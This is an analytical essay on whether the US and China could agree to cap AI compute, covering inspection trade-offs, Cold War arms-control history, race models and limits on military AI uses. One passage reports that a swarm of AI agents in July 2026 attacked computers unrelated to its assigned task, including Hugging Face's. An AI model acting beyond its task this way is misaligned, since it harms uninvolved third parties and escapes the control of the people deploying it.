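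How the leading country expects its lead to change also affects which cap it should want. A freeze would appeal to Washington if it expected its lead to shrink, because the freeze would preserve the present ratio, but if it expected the lead to grow, a freeze would prevent that growth. Anyone who thinks the lead is fragile but still rejects every kind of cap must have another reason, usually the belief that China would cheat.

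### Could the United States recover a lost lead?

Suppose an equal ceiling held until both countries in the example had 100 units, and then the agreement collapsed. China would keep the chips it had added under the agreement, so if both countries went back to doubling their compute every year, they would stay level indefinitely. If US compute grew 2.5-fold a year while China's only doubled, the old five-to-one advantage would take about seven years to return.

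But this calculation probably overstates the danger. The United States leads in making chips as well as in owning them, and a cap on holdings would not transfer Nvidia's designs or TSMC's factories to China. If the agreement collapsed, American companies could therefore rebuild their lead much faster than the example assumes. Their advantage would be even bigger if the chipmakers had kept their factories busy in the meantime by selling to other countries.

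Export controls would also affect how soon China reached an equal ceiling. The 2.3-year figure assumes that the follower keeps doubling its compute each year, which China may not manage without foreign chips. At 50 percent growth a year, reaching the ceiling would take four years. An equal ceiling that left the controls in place would therefore begin to resemble a freeze, and Beijing would probably demand that they be eased before accepting it.

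The fear of permanent loss makes most sense if AI is about to become much more powerful. Anthropic expects systems capable of transforming the economy by 2028. If it is right, a cap adopted now would hold the United States back when a lead mattered most, and regaining the lead in the 2030s would do little to make up for that. Someone who expects slower progress has much less reason to fear that a few years of parity would do lasting damage.

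### Whether shared danger outweighs the lead

The case for resisting a cap assumes that the main danger comes from the other country. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their assigned task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could hijack computers across the internet (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He called on developers to slow down, and wants the United States and other democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as well.

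If the danger is large enough, even a country that is sure to win should prefer an agreement. Suppose winning the race is worth 50, but racing carries a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which the winner loses 1,000. The expected loss from disaster is 100, twice the value of winning. An agreement that removed this risk would leave the leader better off even if the follower caught up.

The follower also has to believe in the danger. The New Indian Express describes how researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, modeled a race between two countries. The model's inputs include the gap between the countries, the size of the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control. Depending on these, both countries pause, both race, or both would like to pause but don't trust each other. In a fourth outcome, the leader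 pauses and the follower races to catch up. According to the newspaper, this outcome disappears when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but reducing the follower's supply of chips does not have the same effect. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that evidence about accidents could keep the follower from racing while the leader pauses, which export controls can't do.

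Neither president seems close to accepting that the danger outweighs the competition. Trump called the idea of AI taking over a "hoax", and senior executives in Chinese AI companies have generally not asked for a slowdown, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. Even Amodei says that a slowdown must not allow Beijing to overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

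Cold War history suggests that attitudes can change quickly after a frightening event. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that rivals weigh the shared benefits of a deal against their wish to get the best terms, and that today's leaders see little harm in having no deal. Washington and Moscow came to see the harm only after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and within a year they agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. The Hugging Face attack was far less serious, and two months later the United States and China agreed only on a channel for reporting incidents, which seems roughly proportionate to how much the attack frightened them.

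### Why China would object to a freeze

If China complied, a freeze would remove most American objections to an equal ceiling, because it would keep China's compute to at most one fifth of the American level for as long as the agreement lasted. But Goldstein and Salib (2026), who want the two countries to slow AI development together, conclude in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

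China also faces a commitment problem, because the United States cannot credibly promise never to use a permanent advantage to extract concessions. In the example, a freeze would prevent the follower from building more chips to resist such demands.

Nobody has publicly offered Beijing a freeze, so the closest evidence of how it would respond is its reaction to Amodei's essay. The essay called for a slowdown but also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). The Global Times, a tabloid controlled by the Communist Party, called this a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). Its editorial accused Amodei of wanting to "strangle" China's development first and negotiate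 a slowdown only after the gap had widened (ABC Color, *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU*, 2026). McGuire openly recommends nearly the same order of steps.

The Foreign Ministry used milder language. Asked about the calls for a slowdown, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). A day later he said that China takes the risks of AI seriously and wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing it (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). Neither statement rules out limits on compute, but they suggest that Beijing would resist limits designed in Washington, particularly if they came with tighter export controls.

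Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecommunications analyst, told the Global Times that leaders who find it increasingly hard to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down. Dodge and Hochberg say that those who are behind want this too. Both can be right, because a freeze protects the leader's advantage while an equal ceiling helps the follower catch up.

McGuire reports that leading strategists in China's People's Liberation Army apply Ma's suspicion to arms control generally, describing it as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. American records give this view some support. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* quotes a May 1969 memo in which Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, told President Richard Nixon that an agreement with the Soviet Union could "freeze or codify" the strategic relationship in a way that preserved equality at worst and an American edge at best.

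The negotiations that followed, over missiles designed to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads, show how hard it is to get a rival to accept unequal limits. The Pentagon's leaders believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better defense than anything the Soviets could build. In 1971 the American side asked for four defensive bases for every Soviet one, and later for two for every Soviet one. The Soviets insisted on equal numbers, and Nixon and Kissinger concluded that Moscow would accept nothing else. The 1972 treaty allowed each country two bases.

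Domestic politics had made an equal limit easier for Washington to accept. The Pentagon originally wanted a dozen missile-defense bases, but the Senate approved the first phase only on a tie-breaking vote in 1969. Once the Pentagon's leaders doubted that Congress would pay for more, they supported a low limit for both countries, because the United States would give up little it could have built. They began asking for an unequal limit after Congress seemed willing to fund more bases.

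American companies have already built a large lead in compute, and investors are paying to extend it. An equal cap on both countries would therefore require the United States to give up much more than the 1972 treaty did. Washington would probably resist a cap less if electricity shortages or falling investment stopped American companies from using their advantage.

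## Why would the country with less compute resist inspections?

If the two countries agreed to cap compute, the United States would want to check how many chips China had. An accurate count would also show how far behind China was and which of its weaknesses would be easiest to exploit. China might therefore refuse inspectors even if it meant to keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this problem the transparency–security trade-off and argue that it is the main reason countries so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

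### How much monitoring a deal needs

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one country can arm and the other monitors it. For a compute cap, we can think of China as the country that might arm, by secretly adding chips above the limit, and of the United States as the monitor. The two bargain over everything they dispute, round after round. Each round has four steps:

1. The monitor either offers terms or takes costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms buildup of its own.
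2. The other country decides whether to admit inspectors, and then accepts or rejects the terms.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest in arming, which costs something and may fail.
4. If the investment succeeds, everyone can see the result. If it fails, the monitor may still detect the attempt, and inspectors make detection more likely.

Without a deal, the country with less compute arms because greater strength will win it better terms later. The monitor then either tolerates the buildup or responds to it, and either way resources are wasted. Under a deal, the monitor offers better terms in return for restraint and withdraws them if it catches the other country cheating.

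A deal without inspectors is possible when the following condition holds, in slightly simplified notation:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

- δ is the value a country places on the next round compared with the present one.
- λ is the chance that one round of investment succeeds.
- τ is the chance that the monitor detects an investment that has not yet succeeded, using only satellites, spies and other unilateral monitoring.
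- S is the surplus, meaning the total value the two countries save by having a deal instead of competing.
- G is the gain from arming successfully, compared with what the country would get if the monitor caught and punished it.
- k is the cost of one round of investment.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the largest reward the monitor can offer for restraint, multiplied by the chance that a cheater loses that reward. The cheater loses it if the arming succeeds and becomes visible, or if the arming fails and the monitor detects the attempt.

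Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2, k is 0.1, S is 1 and G is 3. The temptation is 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 − 0.1, or 0.44. The left side is 0.18 + 0.72τ, so τ must be at least 0.26/0.72, or about 0.36. If the monitor has at least about a 36 percent chance of detecting an attempt in each round, cheating brings no net gain and the two countries don't need inspectors.

The minimum chance of detection rises quickly when cheating becomes more attractive. If the gain from arming were 5 instead of 3, the monitor would need 86 percent. If the gain stayed at 3 but each attempt had a 30 percent chance of success, it would need 70 percent. A bigger surplus lowers the minimum, because the cheater has more to lose.

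The amount of monitoring needed also depends on the size of the limit. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less. Similarly, hiding 10,000 chips would matter much less under a cap of a million than under a cap of 50,000.

Unilateral monitoring probably can't support a tight cap on compute. Satellites can find large data centers, but they can't count the chips inside. Epoch AI's central guess is that outsiders have discovered only a quarter of the chip smuggling into China. This suggests that a determined government could hide many chips, although the figure isn't the same quantity as τ.

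### How much monitoring a deal can survive

Inspectors could make detection as likely as necessary. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether the country was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. On this argument, the fear of Chinese cheating, which leads Dodge and Hochberg to oppose every cap, would be a reason to demand inspectors. But the argument assumes that the monitoring country could respond to cheating as effectively under the deal as without one. A leading country that had stopped buying chips might need months to start again, so its inspectors would have to detect cheating early.

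In practice, inspectors also learn other things, which can make breaking the deal more attractive to the monitor. In the example, the two countries divide a value of 1 in each round, which adds up to 10 over time when δ is 0.9. Suppose that in a conflict without inspections, the monitor would get 7 and the other country 2, with the remaining 1 lost to waste that a deal would avoid. If the other country had armed successfully, it would get 5 from a conflict instead of 2, which is the gain of 3 used above.

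Now suppose that inspectors discover weaknesses, so that the monitor expects more than 7 from a conflict. The monitor could exploit what it has learned, and the inspected country could expel the inspectors and arm. The deal lasts only if both countries prefer it to their best way of breaking it. With these numbers, that is possible only if the monitor's expected value from conflict stays below about 7.5.

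If inspections strict enough to deter cheating raised that value to 7.2, a deal would still be possible. If they raised it to 8, the monitor would do better by exploiting what it had learned, so the inspected country couldn't safely let the inspectors in. A deal can therefore work only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating is no more than the inspected country can safely accept.

In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend their model to two countries that can both arm and both inspect. They find that a severe trade-off for either country is enough to rule out an agreement that depends on inspections. So a chip count that Washington considered harmless could be unacceptable to Beijing.

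### Britain's bare cupboard and Saddam's palaces

British records from the early 1930s show that the government opposed arms inspections because they would reveal its shortages. The European powers were discussing limits on their armies and air forces, and France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany remained weaker. In 1932 the Admiralty, which ran the navy, warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level" and that this was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. A year later the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard".

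Britain worried about its friends as well as its enemies. It had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help defend France against a German attack, and inspections might have shown the French that this promise was worth very little. The powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections, but they never agreed to limit land or air forces.

This evidence is fairly strong because British officials gave their reasons in private, where they had little need to impress anyone. But Britain was one of several great powers with neglected defenses and was not trying to catch up with a single richer rival. Its behavior shows that a government may resist inspections to hide weakness, whether or not it is behind overall.

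Iraq's resistance to inspections had much worse consequences. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors tried to find out whether Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs. Iraq had suspended them by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, particularly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office.

Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programs and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. In recordings that American forces later captured, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest demands would endanger the regime. Senior American officials mostly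 took Iraq's obstruction of the inspectors as proof that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman rely heavily on the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for the usual explanation of why Saddam Hussein resisted inspections, that he wanted Iran to think he still had banned weapons. Washington isn't running a campaign to overthrow the Chinese government like the one it ran against Saddam, so Beijing has less to fear from inspectors than he did. But the American government openly tries to limit China's supply of chips, and Beijing would expect it to use any inspection for that purpose.

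Coe and Vaynman also find the trade-off in negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The arms races they examine together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

### Was Stalin hiding weakness or a bomb program?

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control atomic energy. According to Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States promised to eliminate its stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other country could build a bomb. The Soviet Union would have had to accept these controls while the United States still had its weapons.

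The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko presented a counterproposal within days. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called it "thoroughly disingenuous" in a June 1946 telegram, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, and said it obscured the basic issue, which was inspection.

Soviet records show that Stalin was willing to offer inspections, at least on paper. A scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that the Soviet position looked weak because Moscow seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov suggested proposing "special inspection bodies" within the system of the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Stalin agreed two days later, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

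He probably didn't expect the offer to lead anywhere. Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. A history of the American bomb program from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, concludes that the Soviets never showed any intention of negotiating seriously. Molotov publicly condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly, which resembles the Chinese objection to a freeze.

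The failure of the Baruch Plan is weak evidence that fear of exposure prevents agreements. Stalin was behind and had reason to fear inspectors, but he also meant to finish his own weapons program. His refusal would have looked much the same whichever motive mattered more.

Later Soviet behavior fits the trade-off better. In 1959 the Soviet Union told the United Nations that foreign inspectors were necessary, but that before disarmament was complete, other countries might use what they learned against Soviet security. A secret paper prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1963 concluded that Moscow's main worry was that access to Soviet territory could help the Americans find targets for a strike on Soviet nuclear forces. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that records of internal Soviet discussions are harder to obtain, so much of this evidence consists of public statements and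 American interpretations.

China has treated its nuclear weapons in a similar way. Its arsenal is much smaller than the American one, and it does not publish how many warheads it has. Secrecy helps protect a small force, because an enemy that doesn't know where all the missiles are can't be confident of destroying them in a first strike. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, remark that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it catches up with the United States. China may be hiding weakness, but it may also want to keep building undisturbed.

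Secrecy would protect China's compute less well than it protects its missiles. A missile on a truck can move every night, but a large data center stays in place and needs a visible power supply. The valuable secrets of a data center are mostly inside the building.

### What inspectors could learn in a Chinese data center

An inspection meant only to count chips could give Washington several other kinds of information:

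- The number of chips would show how well American export controls work. Outside estimates of smuggling are so uncertain that an exact count would tell Washington a great deal.
- The condition of Chinese-made chips would show how often they fail, how fast they run in practice and whose memory they contain. Washington could then judge how badly Huawei needs foreign memory and which controls would hurt it most.
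- Smuggled chips could lead American investigators to the dealers who supplied them, because serial numbers help trace hardware. An honest declaration would therefore put a large source of China's supply at risk.
- Records of who uses the machines could identify military laboratories and the companies that work for them. Washington could impose sanctions on those companies or try to break into their networks.
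- The layout of the site would show which power lines, cooling equipment and network connections would be hardest to replace after sabotage.

Sabotage is a realistic concern, because prominent Americans have proposed threatening it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence modeled on nuclear strategy. If one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, escalating to physical attacks on data centers. The threat would also apply to American projects, but a country that admitted inspectors would make its own sites easier to attack.

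No treaty has provided for inspections of AI data centers, so this list is a forecast. Some of the information is already known, and confirming it would do little further harm. Outside researchers agree, for example, that Huawei produces only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Smuggled hardware and military customers are probably the most sensitive items, because Washington knows much less about them and could act on the information immediately.

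The rules also affect how much an inspection would reveal. An inspector who counts sealed racks learns less than one who can open them or read the operator's records. But stricter inspections are harder to cheat, so Beijing would probably prefer the rules that Washington trusted least.

### Why civilian and military secrets sit together

The same chips that answer customers' questions for an online shop can analyze satellite images for an army. Vaynman and Volpe explain why dual-use technology of this kind, with both civilian and military applications, is difficult to inspect. They distinguish two properties:

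- Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. A battleship looks different from a cargo ship, but a military drone may look just like a commercial one.
- Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Nuclear technology has only a few applications, while aircraft have a great many.

When a technology has low distinguishability, inspectors have to look more closely to detect cheating. If it is also highly integrated, a close look reveals more about the inspected country's other activities. The monitor then demands the kind of inspection that would harm the other side most. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone" for arms control.

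They tested the idea on 24 technologies that countries have used as weapons or as platforms for weapons. Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970 fell into the dead zone. Countries failed to agree on limits for nearly all of these five. The exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, had serious verification problems.

Weapons for attacking satellites show how the two problems combine. American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit these weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, so each side would have needed to inspect the other's spacecraft. By the time of these talks, satellites also supported ordinary military operations and commercial services. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that disclosing information through such inspections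 could create "an unacceptable risk".

Many countries did accept international inspections of their nuclear plants. A plant that enriches uranium for a reactor can also enrich it for a bomb, so outsiders can't easily tell which it is doing. But nuclear plants usually stand apart from other military and industrial activities, so an inspector learns little about a country's wider strength. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also recognized that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb. Other countries accepted inspections for similar reasons.

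Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and think that attempts to control its military applications will fail. But their argument is mainly about algorithms and software. They excluded components such as microprocessors from their data, so their results don't directly test a limit on chips.

A cap on all AI chips, civilian and military, would avoid the first of the two problems, because inspectors would only have to count the chips and would not need to know what each one was doing. Coe and Vaynman consider a similar idea for the interwar period, when governments couldn't tell civilian vehicle production from preparations for war. The great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easier to check but would have meant giving up their economic value. A compute cap is a milder version of that trade-off, since it makes checking simpler by also limiting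 uses that nobody objects to.

The second problem would remain, because an inspector counting chips in a shared data center could still learn who else uses the building. This problem would probably be more serious for China than for the United States. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a country more when its government controls the press, hides information about the economy and is closely involved in the inspected sites. American companies already publish much of what a chip count would reveal, such as their spending on data centers. A Chinese company would have kept any smuggled chips or military customers secret, so an inspection there would reveal more.

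### A follower may be hiding strength

China might resist inspections to hide strength as well as weakness. Coe and Vaynman mention earlier research showing that a country may conceal a strength because a rival that knew about it would take effective countermeasures. If Huawei had found a way to make far more high-bandwidth memory than outsiders believe, an inspection that revealed this would probably lead Washington to tighten its controls on chipmaking equipment. China would do better to keep this secret until its new factories no longer needed foreign machines.

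The estimates of China's compute published in 2026 differ by more than a factor of two, and nobody outside China can be sure that the true figure isn't higher than all of them.

China might refuse inspections because it is weaker than it appears, because it is stronger, or because it plans to cheat, and the United States couldn't tell which from the refusal alone. American officials mistakenly treated Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as evidence that it had weapons. The motives might become easier to tell apart over time, because a country hiding weakness should become more open as it catches up, while one hiding a successful buildup would have more to conceal.

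### What the leader would have to show

Inspections would also threaten American secrets. The most valuable are probably the weights, the numerical settings that make up a finished model, because a thief who copied them would get the model without paying for the training. American developers also want to protect their training methods, which are part of the reason their models are still ahead.

A treaty that only counted chips wouldn't require anyone to hand over model weights, but it would bring foreign officials, possibly including spies, into the buildings where companies store them. China would gain more from stealing an advanced American model than the United States would gain from stealing a less capable Chinese one, so the United States has more to hide about its software, even though China has more to hide about its hardware.

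The United States has often rejected inspections it demanded of others. In the 1920s, American officials expected to lose more than they gained from on-site inspections, partly because Japan might learn about American defenses in the Philippines. In 1951, the CIA warned that thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose sensitive American information. During 1964 talks on freezing the number of missiles and bombers, Washington publicly called for extensive inspections, but American officials privately decided that inspecting some production facilities would not serve the country's interests. Coe and Vaynman report that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself because it was confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame.

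In the 1980s, American officials came to oppose their own plan for unrestricted inspections of intermediate-range missiles, and the United States and the Soviet Union settled on narrower ones. So stronger countries can resist inspections too. If Washington proposed strict inspections of Chinese data centers, a useful test of its sincerity would be whether OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to admit Chinese inspectors under the same rules.

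### A follower may want inspections too

China would also have reasons to inspect the United States. American companies have much better access to advanced chips, so if they secretly exceeded a cap, they could add far more compute than China could match. In the model's terms, the leader would have a high chance of arming successfully, so China would need good monitoring to deter it.

American corporate disclosures would help only partly, because they show how much a company spends on data centers but not which machines the government uses or whether some chips are part of a secret military project. Beijing would probably find it hard to trust an American declaration that no such project existed.

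The Soviet Union had similar concerns and usually resisted inspectors on its own territory. But during the freeze talks of the mid-1960s, it proposed inspections of declared missiles and the factories that made them. Coe and Vaynman presume that it wanted to be able to catch American cheating. China might likewise accept some inspections if it could inspect American data centers in return.

Reciprocity would increase what China gained from an agreement, so Beijing might tolerate more exposure, even though reciprocity alone wouldn't make Chinese sites any safer to inspect. The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as equal access. A rule allowing each side ten visits a year would let Chinese inspectors see a small share of American data centers, while American inspectors could see a much larger share of China's.

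### Would more openness make the race safer?

If two countries are racing to build a dangerous technology, it might seem safer for each to know how far along the other is. During the Second World War, American scientists feared that Germany would build a nuclear bomb first. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Better information about Germany's progress might have slowed the American program, or at least given its scientists more time to check for dangers.

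*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines this question with a mathematical model. Two countries compete to build a powerful military technology, such as an advanced AI system. Each starts with a certain level of capability and chooses how much to invest in safety. Safety work reduces the chance of a disaster that would harm both countries, but slows the country doing it.

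The country with the better performance is more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on the race's "decisiveness". For example, a performance lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and more than 99 percent when it is 10. When decisiveness is high, even a small lead makes winning almost certain, so each country is tempted to neglect safety to gain one.

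The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a country minds losing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the level of enmity. A disaster gives both countries 0. At the maximum enmity of 1, a losing country gets 0 whether or not its rival's technology fails, so it gains nothing from the rival's work on safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared races in which each country knows only its own capability with races in which both capabilities are public. Countries that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while countries that learn they are close cut back sharply on safety to win. On balance, public information reduces the risk of disaster unless the race is highly decisive.

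Inspections could calm or intensify the race between the United States and China, depending partly on what they reveal. The United States has several times as much compute as China, so evidence confirming that gap might calm the race. But the best Chinese models are only about half a year behind the best American ones. If inspections showed that Chinese developers were even closer than Washington believed, American companies could respond by testing their models less thoroughly.

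Whether openness would help also depends on how decisive the AI race is, which people disagree about. Anthropic argues that a lead compounds, which would make the race more decisive. Bauschard doubts that a small lead in models brings dominance, and if that is right, the race is less decisive and openness is more likely to help.

The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues is of little use for predicting whether Beijing would agree to reveal its capabilities, because it measures the risk of a shared disaster and leaves out the possibility that one country could use the information to cut off the other's chips or sabotage its data centers. They also assume for simplicity that both countries' capabilities come from the same range of possibilities, whereas everyone knows that the United States has more compute. Inspections might therefore make the world safer but leave China worse off, in which case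 Washington would have to offer Beijing something in return.

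## Do limits on weapon uses burden both countries more evenly?

A use restriction avoids the main objections to a compute cap. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons forbids both countries the same act, so neither has to accept a lower maximum than the other. Nobody has to count chips, so China can agree without admitting inspectors who might expose its weaknesses, and the United States keeps its lead in compute. Bessent made a similar argument after the Shenzhen meeting, saying that keeping humans involved in major military operations has "nothing to do with competition", The Straits Times reported.

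The same rule can burden two countries very unequally. A ban on fighting at night would hurt an army with good night-vision equipment much more than an army without any. To judge whether a restriction burdens both countries evenly, we need to know how much each would gain from the forbidden use and how far its war plans depend on it. We also need to know whether anyone would notice a breach, because a rule that only one country obeys burdens only that country. The answers are quite different for nuclear launch decisions, autonomous weapons and cyberattacks.

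### Nuclear launch decisions

When President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed that militaries should develop AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", without saying what that would rule out. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that China's official summary echoed the nuclear statement. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to The American Presidency Project's transcript.

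The statement placed almost no burden on the United States, because it had already adopted the same rule as its own policy in 2022. It probably placed little burden on China either. China says it would never use nuclear weapons first, and a country that plans to fire only after an attack has less need to decide within minutes. Few leaders of any country would want to hand this decision to a machine.

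In Coe and Vaynman's model, a breach would therefore bring only a small gain. If the gain were 0.5 instead of the 3 used earlier, with the other numbers unchanged, the temptation to cheat would be 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1, or −0.01. A negative temptation means that a country would lose more than it gained by cheating, so the two countries can keep the deal even if neither has any chance of catching the other.

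This matters because a breach would be nearly impossible to detect. The software that connects warning sensors to missile crews runs in some of the most secret buildings in either country, and satellites can't show whether a person or a program gives the final order.

The burden could become less even over time. In 2023 the Pentagon estimated that China had 500 operational warheads, while the United States had 1,770 deployed. A country with a small arsenal has more reason to fear that a surprise attack could destroy its weapons or kill its leaders before they respond, so it may be more tempted to automate retaliation. Even the Soviet Union, which had a large arsenal, worried enough about losing its leaders in the 1980s to build Perimeter, a system that could order retaliation without them. Officers in a bunker still had to carry out the last step. The Pentagon also expected China to keep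 many more of its weapons at high readiness by 2030, which would leave Chinese leaders less time to decide.

The statement is also narrow, covering the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the systems that warn of an attack, select targets or advise a president. In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a broader text demanding human control over the command and communication systems of nuclear forces, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports a vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain and France, but not China. The text also mentioned the future elimination of nuclear weapons, which may explain some of the opposition. Still, the United States rejected this text on the surrounding systems only a year after it accepted human control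 of the launch decision in 2024.

Observers disagree about whether the 2024 statement could lead to anything larger. Camp and Bachman (2025), who work at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describe it as the most significant result of otherwise modest talks. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, they propose building on it with an official dialogue on military AI.

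McGuire calls the statement sensible but does not think it is a template, for two reasons. First, harder agreements on AI safety would restrict China's development of AI, which the nuclear statement did not do. Second, even among rules on military use, he considers nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", because he knows of no other military capability where both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

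The second claim is easier to test. If McGuire is right, the two countries should refuse any rule on military AI that would take away something they want. The understanding that Bessent described in November 2026 is only weak evidence against him, even though it covers major military actions of every kind. Governments already expect a person to order a major operation, so the rule takes away very little that either military wanted. Autonomous weapons are a better test because both countries want them.

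### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets on its own once someone has activated it. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A drone whose pilot chooses each target by remote control is not autonomous. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI, but AI lets a weapon recognize a wider range of targets and can make its behavior harder to predict.

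Governments have discussed limits for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a new rule. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and its votes show more clearly where the two countries stand.

| Vote | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
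| 2023: concern about autonomous weapons, and a UN report on them | In favor | Abstained |
| 2025: further exchanges on military AI | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| 2026: negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons | Against | Abstained |

The 2023 vote on lethal autonomous weapons was 164 to 5, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that the October 2026 vote was 163 to 5, with the United States now among the five opponents, alongside Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The US shift partly reflects the new administration and partly the resolutions themselves, since a call for a report is easier to support than a call for negotiations.

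China's position has been less clear. In 2018 China told the convention's members that it favored a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined such weapons so narrowly that a machine its operators could switch off might not count. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls the Chinese position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

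The two countries have also diverged on voluntary commitments. The United States led a political declaration in 2023 that calls for human oversight and accountability in military AI. Camp and Bachman count 55 countries that endorsed it, not including China. Both countries endorsed a general call to action at the first international summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, the United States supported a more detailed document that China declined to endorse. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, neither endorsed the final declaration.

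The convention's five-yearly review conference took place in Geneva from November 16 to 20, 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on possible elements of an agreement. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged members to spend one year turning these into a binding treaty, while Washington proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement. Russia delayed the start by objecting to the participation of observers, and kept objecting into the last night.

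The result was a two-year mandate for government experts to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The campaigners' description seems more accurate, because the experts must work by consensus and the countries that blocked a binding mandate this year can block a binding treaty in 2028.

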